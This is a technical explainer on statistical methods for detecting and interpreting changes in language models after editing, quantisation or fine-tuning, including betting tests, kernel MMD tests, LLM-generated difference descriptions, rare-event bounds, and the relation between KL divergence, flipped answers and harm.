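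## Detecting a change from sampled text alone

Many commercial systems return text without probabilities, so testers who can only query them have to detect side effects from samples. The distances described so far are very hard to estimate from samples when responses are long.

### Why counting whole responses fails

Sampling responses from both models and using each response's frequency as its probability gives an estimate of the KL divergence between them. This works for the next token after the Eiffel Tower prompt, where the same few answers keep coming up, but it fails for longer text because almost no response appears twice.

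Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible responses of 50 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones for repeats to be common in a sample. Suppose two responses from the same model have an even chance of matching at each position, independently of the other positions. Then about one in 10¹⁵ pairs of 50-token responses would be identical, and a tester would need about 47 million responses to expect one repeat.

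If a response appears in the original model's sample but not in the edited model's, its estimated probability under the edited model is zero and the forward KL is infinite. Testers often avoid this by adding a small number to every count. Suppose a tester draws 100 responses from each model and all 200 are different. Adding 1 to each count gives a KL of 0.23 nats, while adding 0.01 gives 4.5 nats. These values would be the same whether the models were identical or had nothing in common. Total variation computed from the raw counts would be 1, its maximum, in both cases.

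Workable methods compare something simpler than the whole response, such as a score, the tokens at each position, or how well a written description fits. By the data-processing inequality, a difference in the simpler quantity proves that the distribution of responses has changed. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence that the distribution is unchanged, because the edit may have changed something the method ignores.

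### Scoring each response

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that gives each response a score between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's estimate of its toxicity, and checks whether the original and edited models' scores follow the same distribution. Comparing distributions can reveal an edit that makes a few responses much worse while leaving the average unchanged.

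Their test treats the evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets that the models differ. It works as follows:

1. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and sends the same prompt to both models.
2. A scoring function gives the original model's response a score b and the edited model's response a score b′.
3. A small neural network, φ, converts each score to a number between −q and q, where q is less than ½. It has learned from earlier prompts to give higher numbers to scores that are more typical of the original model.
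4. The tester multiplies the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where ε is the amount of change to tolerate.
5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, the tester stops and reports a change. For a 5% false-alarm rate, α is 0.05 and the threshold is 20. Otherwise, the network also trains on the new scores and the tester moves on to the next prompt.

Suppose the tolerance is zero and every response is either harmless or toxic. The network scores harmless responses 0.3 and toxic ones −0.3. The original model gives toxic responses 10% of the time and the edited model 30% of the time, and the two are independent. The wealth is multiplied by 1.6 when only the edited model's response is toxic, which happens on 27% of prompts, and by 0.4 when only the original's is, which happens on 7%. The logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.063 per prompt on average and reaches ln 20, or about 3, after about 48 prompts.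 If the edited model's rate were also 10%, the logarithm would fall by 0.040 per prompt on average.

The false-alarm guarantee holds because the bets are fair when the two score distributions are the same. In that case, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, and the network has learned only from earlier prompts, so the expected multiplier for the next prompt is exactly 1. By Ville's inequality, wealth that starts at 1 and changes only through such bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the result after every prompt and continue for as long as they like.

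Most standard tests don't allow repeated looks at the data, because each look is another chance of a false alarm. Richter and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated use of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples of numbers come from the same distribution. When both samples came from the same model, the repeated test raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models, while the betting test never exceeded 4.2%. But each rate comes from only 24 runs, so the comparison is between two false alarms and at most one, which is much weaker evidence than the proof.

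The tolerance ε is the largest change the test should ignore. The change is measured as the largest gap in average φ that any permitted network can produce between the two score distributions, and it can't exceed the total variation distance between them. If the change is at most ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

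Richter and colleagues also argue that the test will eventually detect any change larger than ε if the network learns well enough. This is true when ε is zero, but not in general. In the toxicity example, the distance is almost 0.2 when q is close to ½. Yet no network can make the logarithm of the wealth grow by more than 0.063 per prompt, and allowing for the tolerance reduces this growth by ε. With ε = 0.1, the wealth therefore shrinks even though the change is nearly twice the tolerance. A negative result does not prove that the change is within the tolerance.

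Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on harmful answers and saved ten versions of each during training. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least changed versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in almost 80% of runs. The test needed fewer samples to detect larger changes.

In another experiment, closer to a test for side effects, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five groups of ordinary tasks and looked for changes in toxicity. They set ε to 0.0038, the estimated distance between the original model and the same model with different sampling settings. The test detected all five fine-tuned models in every run of up to 4,000 samples. The most toxic of the five, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a version trained specifically to refuse less.

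The test can need far fewer samples when the change is large. With translation quality as the score, it distinguished Llama-3-8B-Instruct from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly all runs after 100 samples. The test flags score changes in either direction, and here it detected an improvement, since Aya was the better translator.

The choice of score determines which side effects the test can find. A toxicity score, for example, would not detect that an edited model's outputs wrongly place the Eiffel Tower in Rome if the wording is polite. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed for very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare phrase triggers. Their experiments did not include factual edits, which may have similarly narrow effects.

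### Comparing the wording of two samples

A kernel two-sample test needs no behaviour score. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two responses are, and checks whether responses from the same model resemble each other more than responses from different models do. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which they define as

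MMD = average similarity of two responses from P + average similarity of two responses from Q − 2 × average similarity of one response from each.

The tester computes this for each prompt and averages over the prompts. If the models are identical, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

The kernel determines what the test can detect. One kernel gives two responses a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. With unlimited samples, it would detect any difference, but it only counts whole responses, and a small sample may contain no repeats. Gao and colleagues got better results with a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. If each word is one token, "The tower is in Paris" and "The tower is in Rome" have a similarity of 4.

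The MMD for the Hamming kernel is

Σᵢ Σᵥ (Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v))²,

where Pᵢ(v) is the original model's overall probability of writing token v at position i, whatever it wrote before, and Qᵢ(v) is the edited model's. For the single next token in the Eiffel Tower example, the sum is 0.061. These probabilities are easy to estimate because individual tokens recur even when whole responses don't.

However, the kernel ignores how tokens combine. For example, when a prompt asks for a capital and its country, the original model might answer "Paris France" half the time and "Rome Italy" half the time, while the edited model answers "Paris Italy" and "Rome France" equally often. Every answer from the edited model is wrong, but each word is as common at each position as before, so the MMD is zero. The kernel can also exaggerate harmless changes. If an edited model starts its responses with "Well", every later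 token moves one position and no longer lines up with the original's.

The tester can use a permutation test to check whether an observed MMD is larger than chance would produce. The tester pools the responses to each prompt, randomly relabels them as original or edited, and recomputes the MMD. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled MMDs that are at least as large as the observed one. A tester with plenty of access to the original model can instead draw many pairs of samples from it and see how large the MMD gets without any edit.

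Gao and colleagues tested the method on 25 Wikipedia passages, which the models continued for up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 responses per prompt from each model, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. (Watermarking biases the choice of tokens so that software can later recognise the text.) Its power varied widely between models. The test detected 8-bit quantisation in 79% of trials for Llama-3 8B but in only 8% for Llama-3.1 8B, where the false-alarm rate was 5%. As responses got longer, the Hamming test lost less power than tests that count exact repeats.

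The fine-tuning experiment is the most relevant to editing. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on code with a small learning rate, then tested it on the Wikipedia passages. The test detected the change more than half the time after 42 training steps, although the passages were unrelated to code. They suggest that confining a change to one kind of text may be difficult in model editing too. But they used full fine-tuning, so the result does not show how easily the test would detect a single ROME edit.

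They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 produced text detectably different from that of Meta's published weights. A detected difference does not identify its cause. The test easily detects temperature changes, so a service that uses the right weights but handles the temperature setting differently would also fail.

Some later methods make the comparison easier by restricting the output. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an AI agent selects on a set of prompts. Each prompt has only a few options, so choices repeat often and the exact-match kernel works well. Chauvin and colleagues get the same advantage by using near-tied single-token outputs. However, a change in tool choice is weak evidence about the content of longer responses.

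A tester who has the original model's weights but only text from the edited model can also use the original model's probabilities. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents one such method. As *DiFR* (2025) explains it, the tester samples one response per prompt from the edited model and typically 100 from the original, then uses the original model's probabilities to rank the edited model's response among the others. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so ranks that cluster across prompts are evidence of a change.

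### Asking a model to describe the difference

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to propose descriptions of how two models differ, then tests each description on new responses. This can reveal changes that a toxicity score or an MMD would not have led a tester to suspect, such as a model starting to write about Albania.

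The experiment used ten successive ROME edits to Llama-3-8B, based on questions derived from ZsRE. One edit gave Tirana, Albania, as the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died, and another gave Tajikistan as the place for Mohammad Naseem. Others changed dates, parents and universities.

The prompts came from three collections. Persona has questions about whether the model would say particular statements, in 135 categories such as agreeableness or desire for power. BOLD has openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish, which the researchers sorted into 50 groups by meaning. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and the researchers sorted these questions into 15 groups. Both models wrote responses of up to 112 tokens at a temperature of 1.

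For each group, the researchers held out some prompts for testing. They gave a strong model, GPT-5, 20 responses from each model to the remaining prompts and asked for a short description of the difference. The judge, a cheaper model from the Qwen family, then received the description and one response to a held-out prompt, without being told which model had written it. It rated from 0 to 100 how well the response matched the description of the original model, and made 200 of these ratings per description.

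If a description is useful, the original model's responses should tend to get higher ratings than the edited model's. A one-sided Mann-Whitney test checks this using only the order of the ratings. The effect size is the AUC, the probability that a random response from the original model gets a higher rating than a random one from the edited model, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the judge did no better than chance. A description that reverses the two models has an AUC below 0.5 and fails, even if the difference is real.

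Testing 135 descriptions at the 5% level would produce about seven false positives even if the models were identical. Pope and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted descriptions to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with 0.05 × i/135. It then finds the last p-value below its limit and accepts that description and all those before it. A description that passes alone needs a p-value below 0.00037, but if 41 pass, the largest of their p-values only has to be below 0.015. About two of those 41 might be false positives.

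The results, averaged over three runs, were:

| Prompts | Descriptions tested | Descriptions validated | Mean AUC, same group of prompts | Mean AUC, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 135 | 41.0 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 | 0.681 |

According to one validated description, the original model described people in the BOLD prompts as entertainers, while the edited model often described them as political figures with ties to the USSR or Albania. This description had an AUC of 0.877. According to another, the edited model digressed into politics and human rights in Belarus, Tajikistan and Albania. Other descriptions said that the edited model turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales, and that it was more likely to justify deception or harm.

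Pope and colleagues suggest that the Albanian theme came from the edit to Tirana and that the questionnaires came from the question format of the edits. Both explanations are plausible, but the team tested neither. A good test would be to make ten edits about another country, such as Peru, and check whether the theme changed to that country.

The standard Persona benchmark, which measures the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, had shown an average absolute change of only about 0.015 per category. Pope and colleagues fairly present this as a failure of single-token tests. It doesn't show that output distributions fail in general, because the benchmark covers only two tokens at one position, and averaging over a category's statements can cancel opposite shifts. A divergence computed over whole responses would include every difference that their judge could detect.

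Their results even give a minimum for the total variation between the two models' responses. No judge can achieve a given AUC unless the total variation is at least

1 − √(2(1 − AUC)).

The AUCs of validated descriptions are probably somewhat too high, because only descriptions with good results pass validation. In a run with the same judge, the mean AUC over all descriptions, validated or not, was 0.627 across the three collections. This implies an average total variation of at least about 0.14, roughly nine times the average change in the yes-or-no probabilities. The true value could be much higher, since a better description or judge might separate the models more easily.

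The number of validated descriptions also depends on the judge. In the same run, an average of 29.3 descriptions per collection passed with the Qwen judge, 16.7 with GPT-5-nano and 14.0 with a small Gemini model. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much damage an edit did, although it can rank edits if the judge and prompts stay the same. Validation also doesn't confirm every part of a description, since one that mentions tone, politics and formatting can pass because of only one of them.

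The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Pope and colleagues also audited a version of Llama-2-7B edited to unlearn its knowledge of Harry Potter. No description passed validation on the Persona prompts and fewer than one on average passed on TruthfulQA, but ten passed on BOLD. The edited model tended to leave factual sentences unfinished or complete them vaguely, and none of the validated descriptions mentioned Harry Potter.

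### What a sample without bad outcomes guarantees

Once an audit has suggested a specific side effect, the tester can define a label for it, such as "mentions Albania without being asked", and count how many fresh responses fit the label. A count of zero puts an upper limit on how common the side effect is likely to be, but does not prove that it never happens.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose two such limits for information that a model should have forgotten. For a yes-or-no event, they use the Clopper-Pearson bound. If an event has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound,

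1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an event appears in none of 100 sampled responses, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is 3.0%. If the rate were any higher, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no events in the sample.

The other limit is for scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of a secret text that a response reveals. It uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of scores can be from the true one. The probability that the next response scores above x is at most the observed share above x plus

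√(ln(1/α) / (2n)).

For 100 responses and 95% confidence, the added margin is 12.2 percentage points. So even if no response scored above x, the tester can only conclude that at most 12.2% of future responses will.

| Responses, none of them bad | Upper bound for a yes-or-no event | Upper bound from general scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 12.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.9% |
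| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.2% |

The bound for a yes-or-no event shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the bound for general scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To show that a bad outcome occurs less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 clean responses with the yes-or-no bound and about 15,000 with the general bound. Binary labels are therefore much better for certifying that a named event is rare.

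The general bound is looser because it covers every threshold at once, so the tester can choose x after seeing the scores. A tester who fixes one threshold in advance can label each response by whether its score exceeds that threshold and apply the Clopper-Pearson bound, while still keeping the detailed scores. This gives the 3.0% limit from the same 100 responses. The gap is much smaller for common events. If 50 of 100 responses exceed the threshold, the Clopper-Pearson bound is about 59% and the general bound is about 62%.

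Scholten and colleagues show why sampling is necessary. They tested a Llama-2 model that had undergone unlearning for Harry Potter. The model appeared to have forgotten the relevant facts under greedy decoding, but its sampled responses still contained correct answers. The upper bound on the rate of correct answers was above 10% for 38% of the questions. Greedy decoding can easily miss information that appears in one response out of ten.

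These bounds describe one model. If the edited model produces no bad outcomes in 100 responses, such outcomes are probably rare, but the tester can't tell whether the edit changed their frequency. Testing for an increase requires sampling the original model too. If the original produces no bad outcomes in 100 responses, a one-sided exact test at the 5% level detects an increase only if the edited model produces at least five in 100.

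Labelling errors weaken the guarantee. If a judge recognises only half of all bad responses, a limit of 3% on flagged responses allows a true rate of 6%. The bounds also apply only to the prompts the tester sampled. Scholten and colleagues calculate them separately for each fixed prompt, so 100 clean responses to one question don't bound the rate for a rewording of it. A tester can instead draw a new prompt at random for each response, which bounds the average rate over that collection of prompts. But if an event occurs only on one prompt in a thousand, and every time on that prompt, 100 such draws have a 90% chance of missing it.

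## What the size of a divergence says about changed answers and harm

Suppose a tester finds an average KL divergence of 0.04 nats between an original model and an edited one. To interpret this number, the tester needs to know roughly how many answers changed and whether the changes did any harm.

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) examines how many answers change in 802 compressed or slightly disturbed copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The copies cover nine kinds of change, including quantisation, pruning, removing whole layers and adding random noise to the weights. Felicio fed each copy and its original the same texts and recorded KL, total variation and the flip rate (here, the share of positions where the most likely token changed).

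The flip rate was close to the average total variation: the median ratio was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. So an average total variation of 0.04 suggests that about 4% of the top tokens changed.

KL is harder to convert into a flip rate, the share of top tokens that change. The flip rate grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL, but the factor ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. A KL of 0.04 nats could therefore mean a flip rate anywhere from 2.6% to 11.3%.

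Felicio also tested the total-variation ratio on new material, with predictions fixed in advance. On Python code, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested. Felicio then tested 38 compressed versions of three further models, which either used real inference software or came from public releases, and 37 had a ratio in the expected range. The weakest result was a median ratio of 0.91, for one of these three models on code.

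### Why flips follow the square root of KL

Suppose a change to the model adds ε·d(v) to the logit of each token v, where d is the pattern of the shift and ε its size. The new probabilities are

Q(v) = P(v) exp(ε d(v)) / Z, with Z = Σ P(v) exp(ε d(v)).

The log ratio ln(P(v)/Q(v)) is then ln Z − ε d(v), and averaging it under P gives

D(P‖Q) = ln Z − ε × mean(d).

For small ε, ln Z is approximately ε × mean(d) + ½ε² × variance(d), with the mean and variance taken under P. The terms in ε cancel, which leaves

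D(P‖Q) ≈ ½ε² × variance(d).

The gap between the log probabilities of the top two tokens, a and b, changes by ε(d(a) − d(b)). By the earlier estimate, the flip rate is half the average size of this change multiplied by the density of near ties. Doubling ε therefore doubles the flip rate but quadruples KL.

Total variation grows in proportion to ε as well, so its ratio to the flip rate should stay roughly constant. A case with only two tokens shows why that constant is near one. If the first token leads by g nats, its probability is s(g) = 1/(1 + e^−g), and a small shift Δ in the lead changes this probability by s(g)(1 − s(g))|Δ|, which is the total variation. If the leads are spread evenly with density ρ, the average total variation is

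ρ|Δ| × ∫ s(g)(1 − s(g)) dg = ρ|Δ|/2,

because s(1 − s) is the slope of s, which rises from ½ to 1 as the lead grows from zero. The estimate of the flip rate is also ρ|Δ|/2.

In real models, large leads are rarer than in this evenly spread case, which raises the ratio, but the probabilities of tokens outside the top two also change, which lowers it. Felicio found that these effects largely cancel. The ratio near one is therefore a pattern in language models' output distributions and isn't guaranteed for every kind of change.

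The square-root rule also works only for small divergences. In Felicio's data, it held up to about 0.25 nats and underestimated the number of flips above 1 nat. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its approximation predicted how small parameter changes would shift the margins of known facts, with correlations of at least 0.974, but five predictions about forgetting that relied on it failed on new data. In one model, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any the researchers had tested the approximation on.

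### Why the same KL can mean different numbers of flips

The conversion factor varies mainly because a reported KL is an average over many predictions. Suppose one test has a KL of 0.01 nats at each of 100 positions, while another has 1 nat at a single position and zero at the other 99. Both average 0.01 nats. In the first test, every prediction has shifted a little, so the top answer may change wherever two candidates were nearly tied, while in the second it can change at one position at most.

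Felicio separates this effect from the others with an identity:

flip rate / √(average KL) = (flip rate / average TV) × (average TV / average √KL) × (average √KL / √(average KL)).

The last factor measures how evenly the divergence is spread across positions. It is 1 if every position has the same KL, as in the first test above, and 0.1 in the second. In the real data it ranged from 0.31 to 0.82, while the middle factor stayed between 0.44 and 0.51. The evenness factor had a median of 0.38 on answers to school mathematics problems, where most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. On Wikipedia text the median was 0.75, and this difference alone roughly doubles the number of flips for a given KL.

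This makes KL unreliable for comparing results from different reports. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more flips had the lower distance:

| Pairs compared | KL in the wrong order | Total variation in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same texts | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

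A tester who can run both models should count the changed answers directly, since this takes no more computation than computing a distance between their output distributions. The conversion is useful to readers of published results, which usually report only KL divergence.

### How far probabilities must move to change the top token

One relation between total variation and flips needs no approximation. Suppose the original model's top token is a and the edited model's is b. Then Q(b) is at least Q(a), so

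P(a) − P(b) ≤ [P(a) − Q(a)] + [Q(b) − P(b)].

Total variation is the total probability lost by tokens that became less likely, which equals the total gained by tokens that became more likely. If an edit changes the top token from a to b, neither a's loss nor b's gain can exceed the total variation. Because b ends up at least as likely as a, the loss and gain must add up to at least P(a) − P(b), the gap between the two tokens in the original model. That gap is at least the original model's margin, the difference in probability between its top two tokens. The top token can therefore change only if the total variation is at least half the margin.

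For the Eiffel Tower prompt, "Paris" led "Rome" by 0.60 to 0.10 before the edit, a margin of 0.50. Changing the top token would have required a total variation of at least 0.25. The edit caused only 0.23, so we know from the total variation alone that "Paris" was still the top token.

The bound is much less informative when applied to averages. If a share F of the predictions have margins below h, the flip rate is at most F + 2 × (average total variation)/h. With an average total variation of 0.01 and 5% of margins below 0.2, the limit is 15%, whereas the usual ratio gives an estimate of about 1%. The flip rates of Felicio's copies were typically 16% of what the bound allowed.

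### Applying the conversion to edited models

Felicio expects the near-one ratio to carry over to changes that move the logits roughly like random noise, but warns that fine-tuning needs a separate check. Edits also differ from random noise because they push the model towards particular answers.

Liu and colleagues published KL and top-1 overlap for their MEMIT edits to Llama-3, which allows a partial check. The changed share in the table below is 100% minus the overlap. The ratios throughout this comparison are new calculations from the published figures, and Liu and colleagues do not report them.

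| Penalty λ | CounterFact: KL | Top tokens changed | Ratio to √KL | ZsRE: KL | Top tokens changed | Ratio to √KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500,000 | 0.015 | 4.6% | 0.38 | 0.046 | 17.4% | 0.81 |
| 150,000 | 0.127 | 13.5% | 0.38 | 0.448 | 44.0% | 0.66 |
| 15,000 | 0.431 | 23.2% | 0.35 | 0.659 | 56.4% | 0.69 |
| 1,500 | 0.539 | 25.7% | 0.35 | 0.761 | 61.6% | 0.71 |
| 150 | 0.552 | 25.9% | 0.35 | 1.032 | 70.6% | 0.69 |

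The square-root rule works well within CounterFact, where the ratio stays between 0.35 and 0.38 even though KL grows by a factor of 37 from the first row to the last. The rule fails across datasets, since a KL of 0.431 nats on CounterFact goes with 23.2% of top tokens changed, while a KL of 0.448 nats on ZsRE goes with 44.0%.

The ZsRE ratios are all above the highest that Felicio found, 0.57. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues measured only the first token after each prompt, where a model often has several plausible ways to begin, while Felicio averaged over whole texts, in which many tokens are nearly certain. The direction of the shifts may matter too. Compression narrows the top token's lead about as often as it widens it, but ZsRE edits may teach the model to begin with a bare answer, which would narrow the lead of its previous opening. If every shift narrowed the lead, the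 flip rate would be about twice as high for the same KL.

Liu and colleagues did not report total variation, but by Pinsker's inequality its average for the most lightly edited model on ZsRE is at most √(0.046/2), or 0.152. Since 17.4% of the top tokens changed, the flip rate was at least 1.15 times the average total variation. If total variation were related to √KL as it is in Felicio's data, the ratio would be about 1.6 or more, well above the usual range. Treating total variation as the flip rate could therefore understate how many answers an edit changed.

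The comparison of editors is more encouraging. On CounterFact, the eight locate-then-edit methods all have ratios of 0.35 or 0.36, although their KL values range from 0.42 to 1.15 nats. Felicio similarly found that different kinds of compression follow nearly the same curve when the model and texts are the same.

WISE, which uses its edited weights only on some prompts, has a ratio of 0.08. Its divergence is probably concentrated on those prompts, as in the example with 1 nat at a single position. This would explain why WISE ranked first by top-1 overlap on ZsRE but seventh by KL. So even on the same model and prompts, the editor with the higher KL may have changed fewer top tokens if it left many prompts untouched.

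### What counts as a large KL

Another way to interpret a KL is to compare it with the effect of familiar changes. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured many pairs of models on the same 10,000 texts. They express KL in bits per byte of text:

| Models compared | Typical KL (bits per byte) |
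|---|---|
| Same training, different random seeds | 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantisation | 0.49 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 |

These values can't be used to judge the size of an edit's next-token KL. At about four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte would be 1.2 nats per token, more than a thousand times the median of 0.0009 nats that Felicio found for rounding weights to 8 bits. The models and quantisation methods differ, but the estimation method probably accounts for more of the gap.

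Kishino and colleagues estimate KL from how much the gap between two models' log probabilities varies from text to text. If quantisation makes nearly every token slightly less likely in one text and slightly more likely in another, these small shifts add up over each text and the estimate becomes large. The average next-token KL does not add up shifts in this way. A tester who wants to use familiar changes as a scale for an edit therefore has to measure both with the same method and on the same prompts.

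### Why distance is not damage

Two changes of the same size can have opposite effects on quality. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, at a KL of 0.10 nats on school mathematics problems. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda selects weights by both their size and how large their inputs usually are. The flip rates were nearly the same, but magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and Wanda raised it by 4.8.

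Distance equals damage only under a strong condition. Suppose T is the true distribution of correct answers, and the measure of damage is the rise in the model's average loss, −ln of the probability it gives the correct answer. This rise is

Σ T(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v)).

If the original model's probabilities match the truth, T equals P and the rise in loss is exactly the forward KL. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) derives this result for tasks that a model has fully learned. If the original model is wrong, the loss can fall instead. An improvement that raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60% gives a KL of 0.33 nats, close to the 0.38 nats from a harmful change that lowers it from 60% to 20%.

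Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of changed results from their direction. If a compressed model differs from the original on V of N questions, and a share f of these differences are improvements, then

new score = old score + V(2f − 1)/N.

With 100 differences on 1,000 questions, the score stays the same if half are improvements and falls by four points if only 30% are.

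One study compared KL with benchmark scores for 28 compressed versions of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all versions, a higher KL went with a lower average score, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. In this group, KL still predicted how many answers switched between right and wrong (0.94 for Qwen, 0.55 for Devstral), but not whether the switches were improvements.

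The evidence against a correlation is weaker than it looks. Nikolić and colleagues chose the limits of the near-original groups so that the correlation within each would not be significant. The groups are also small, with 17 and 16 members. A repeat of the analysis on versions that kept at least 99% of the original score again found no significant correlation, but selecting versions with nearly equal scores also makes a correlation with the score harder to detect. A weak correlation could still exist, though probably not one strong enough to help choose between two good versions.

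Their comparison of individual prompts supports the same conclusion. They took programming problems that exactly one of two compressed models solved and checked whether the model with the lower KL on each problem was the one that solved it. Across five pairs of models, it was only 42% to 49% of the time. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so a response can differ greatly from the original model's wording and still be correct.

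Studies of fine-tuning disagree about whether KL predicts lost abilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL between the fine-tuned and base models, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much a model forgot. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested this with two larger models. Higher KL went with more forgetting on one dataset, but on another it often went with less loss of instruction-following ability. Each correlation rests on only six results, so the second study casts doubt on the rule but doesn't refute it.

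An experiment by Jeong and colleagues shows that factual edits can change many of a model's top tokens without lowering its average benchmark score. They removed the penalty on non-target KL from their editor, KLOD, and again made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3. Agreement with the original model's top tokens on unrelated prompts fell from 44.8% to 9.2%, but the average score on five general benchmarks stayed at 60.8. When they also removed the penalty on prompt KL, agreement fell only a further 7.2 points, to 2.0%, but the benchmark score dropped to 44.2. The benchmarks use different prompts from the agreement test, so the first removal may still have damaged facts that the benchmarks don't cover.

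### Setting a threshold for an alarm

A distance is still useful for deciding which edits need a closer look. The threshold for a closer look must be above the noise, which a tester can measure by comparing the original model with itself. The calculation must also be accurate, because small errors matter most when the distance is small. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that PyTorch's standard KL function understated the average KL for two nearly unchanged 8-bit models by 19.0% and 4.4%. The function also returned negative values at 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens, which is impossible for a true KL.

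The process that changes the model adds its own variation. *SHq* (2026) reports that GPTQ, a common quantisation method, produces different compressed models on different types of graphics processor. *SHq* therefore does not interpret KL differences below about 3% between single runs. That threshold applies to quantisation, and a tester would have to repeat an edit to find the equivalent threshold for it.

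A threshold set just above the noise would flag many harmless changes. It is better to base the threshold on changes that users already accept, such as an 8-bit copy that has performed well in use. A tester with 19 harmless versions of a model could set the threshold at the largest distance among them. If a new version is harmless in the same way, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest distance, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. That figure depends on how closely the reference versions resemble the new one. Harmless compression may spread small shifts over all prompts, while a harmless edit may concentrate them on a few.

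*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* instead sets a fixed threshold: the average total variation must be at most 0.01. The two models could then produce the same next token at least 99% of the time if their random draws were matched as closely as possible. Even the most lightly edited CounterFact model in Liu and colleagues' experiment, with 4.6% of its top tokens changed, would probably fail this standard. But the threshold is meant for replacing a model with a compressed copy, and may be stricter than necessary for judging edits.

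The same paper also sets a KL threshold from a tolerable loss of accuracy. It reports that accuracy fell roughly in proportion to KL close to the original model, so one measurement gives the slope. If a version with a KL of 0.05 nats lost 2 points, a tolerance of 0.5 points would give a threshold of 0.0125 nats. This trend can be consistent with the findings of Nikolić and colleagues, because individual versions can scatter too widely around an average trend to be ranked. The two pruning methods on Gemma-3-4B also show that the slope can differ greatly between methods, so a tester would need to calibrate it separately for each editor.

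A threshold on the mean alone can miss severe changes on a few prompts. If the average total variation over 10,000 prompts is 0.01, up to 200 of them could each have a total variation of 0.5. The tester should also set a threshold for the worst prompts, such as the 99th percentile or the maximum. This threshold should be calculated from the same harmless versions and prompts, because the maximum tends to rise with the number of prompts.

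Using two thresholds gives two chances of a false alarm. With 39 harmless versions instead of 19, each threshold has a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, which keeps the combined rate at or below 5%.

The worst prompts mainly show the tester where to look. Nikolić and colleagues found that the 99th percentile of KL was no better than the mean at ranking the near-original versions by quality.

### Testing the consequences of a flagged change

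After a distance flags a change, the tester needs a separate test of whether the change did harm. The one-sided McNemar test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* is suitable for detecting an increase in wrong answers. If the edited model is no worse overall, each switch between right and wrong is at least as likely to be a gain as a loss. Suppose 60 answers switched and 40 of the switches were losses. Sixty tosses of a fair coin give at least 40 heads only about 0.7% of the time, so 40 losses would be good evidence of damage.

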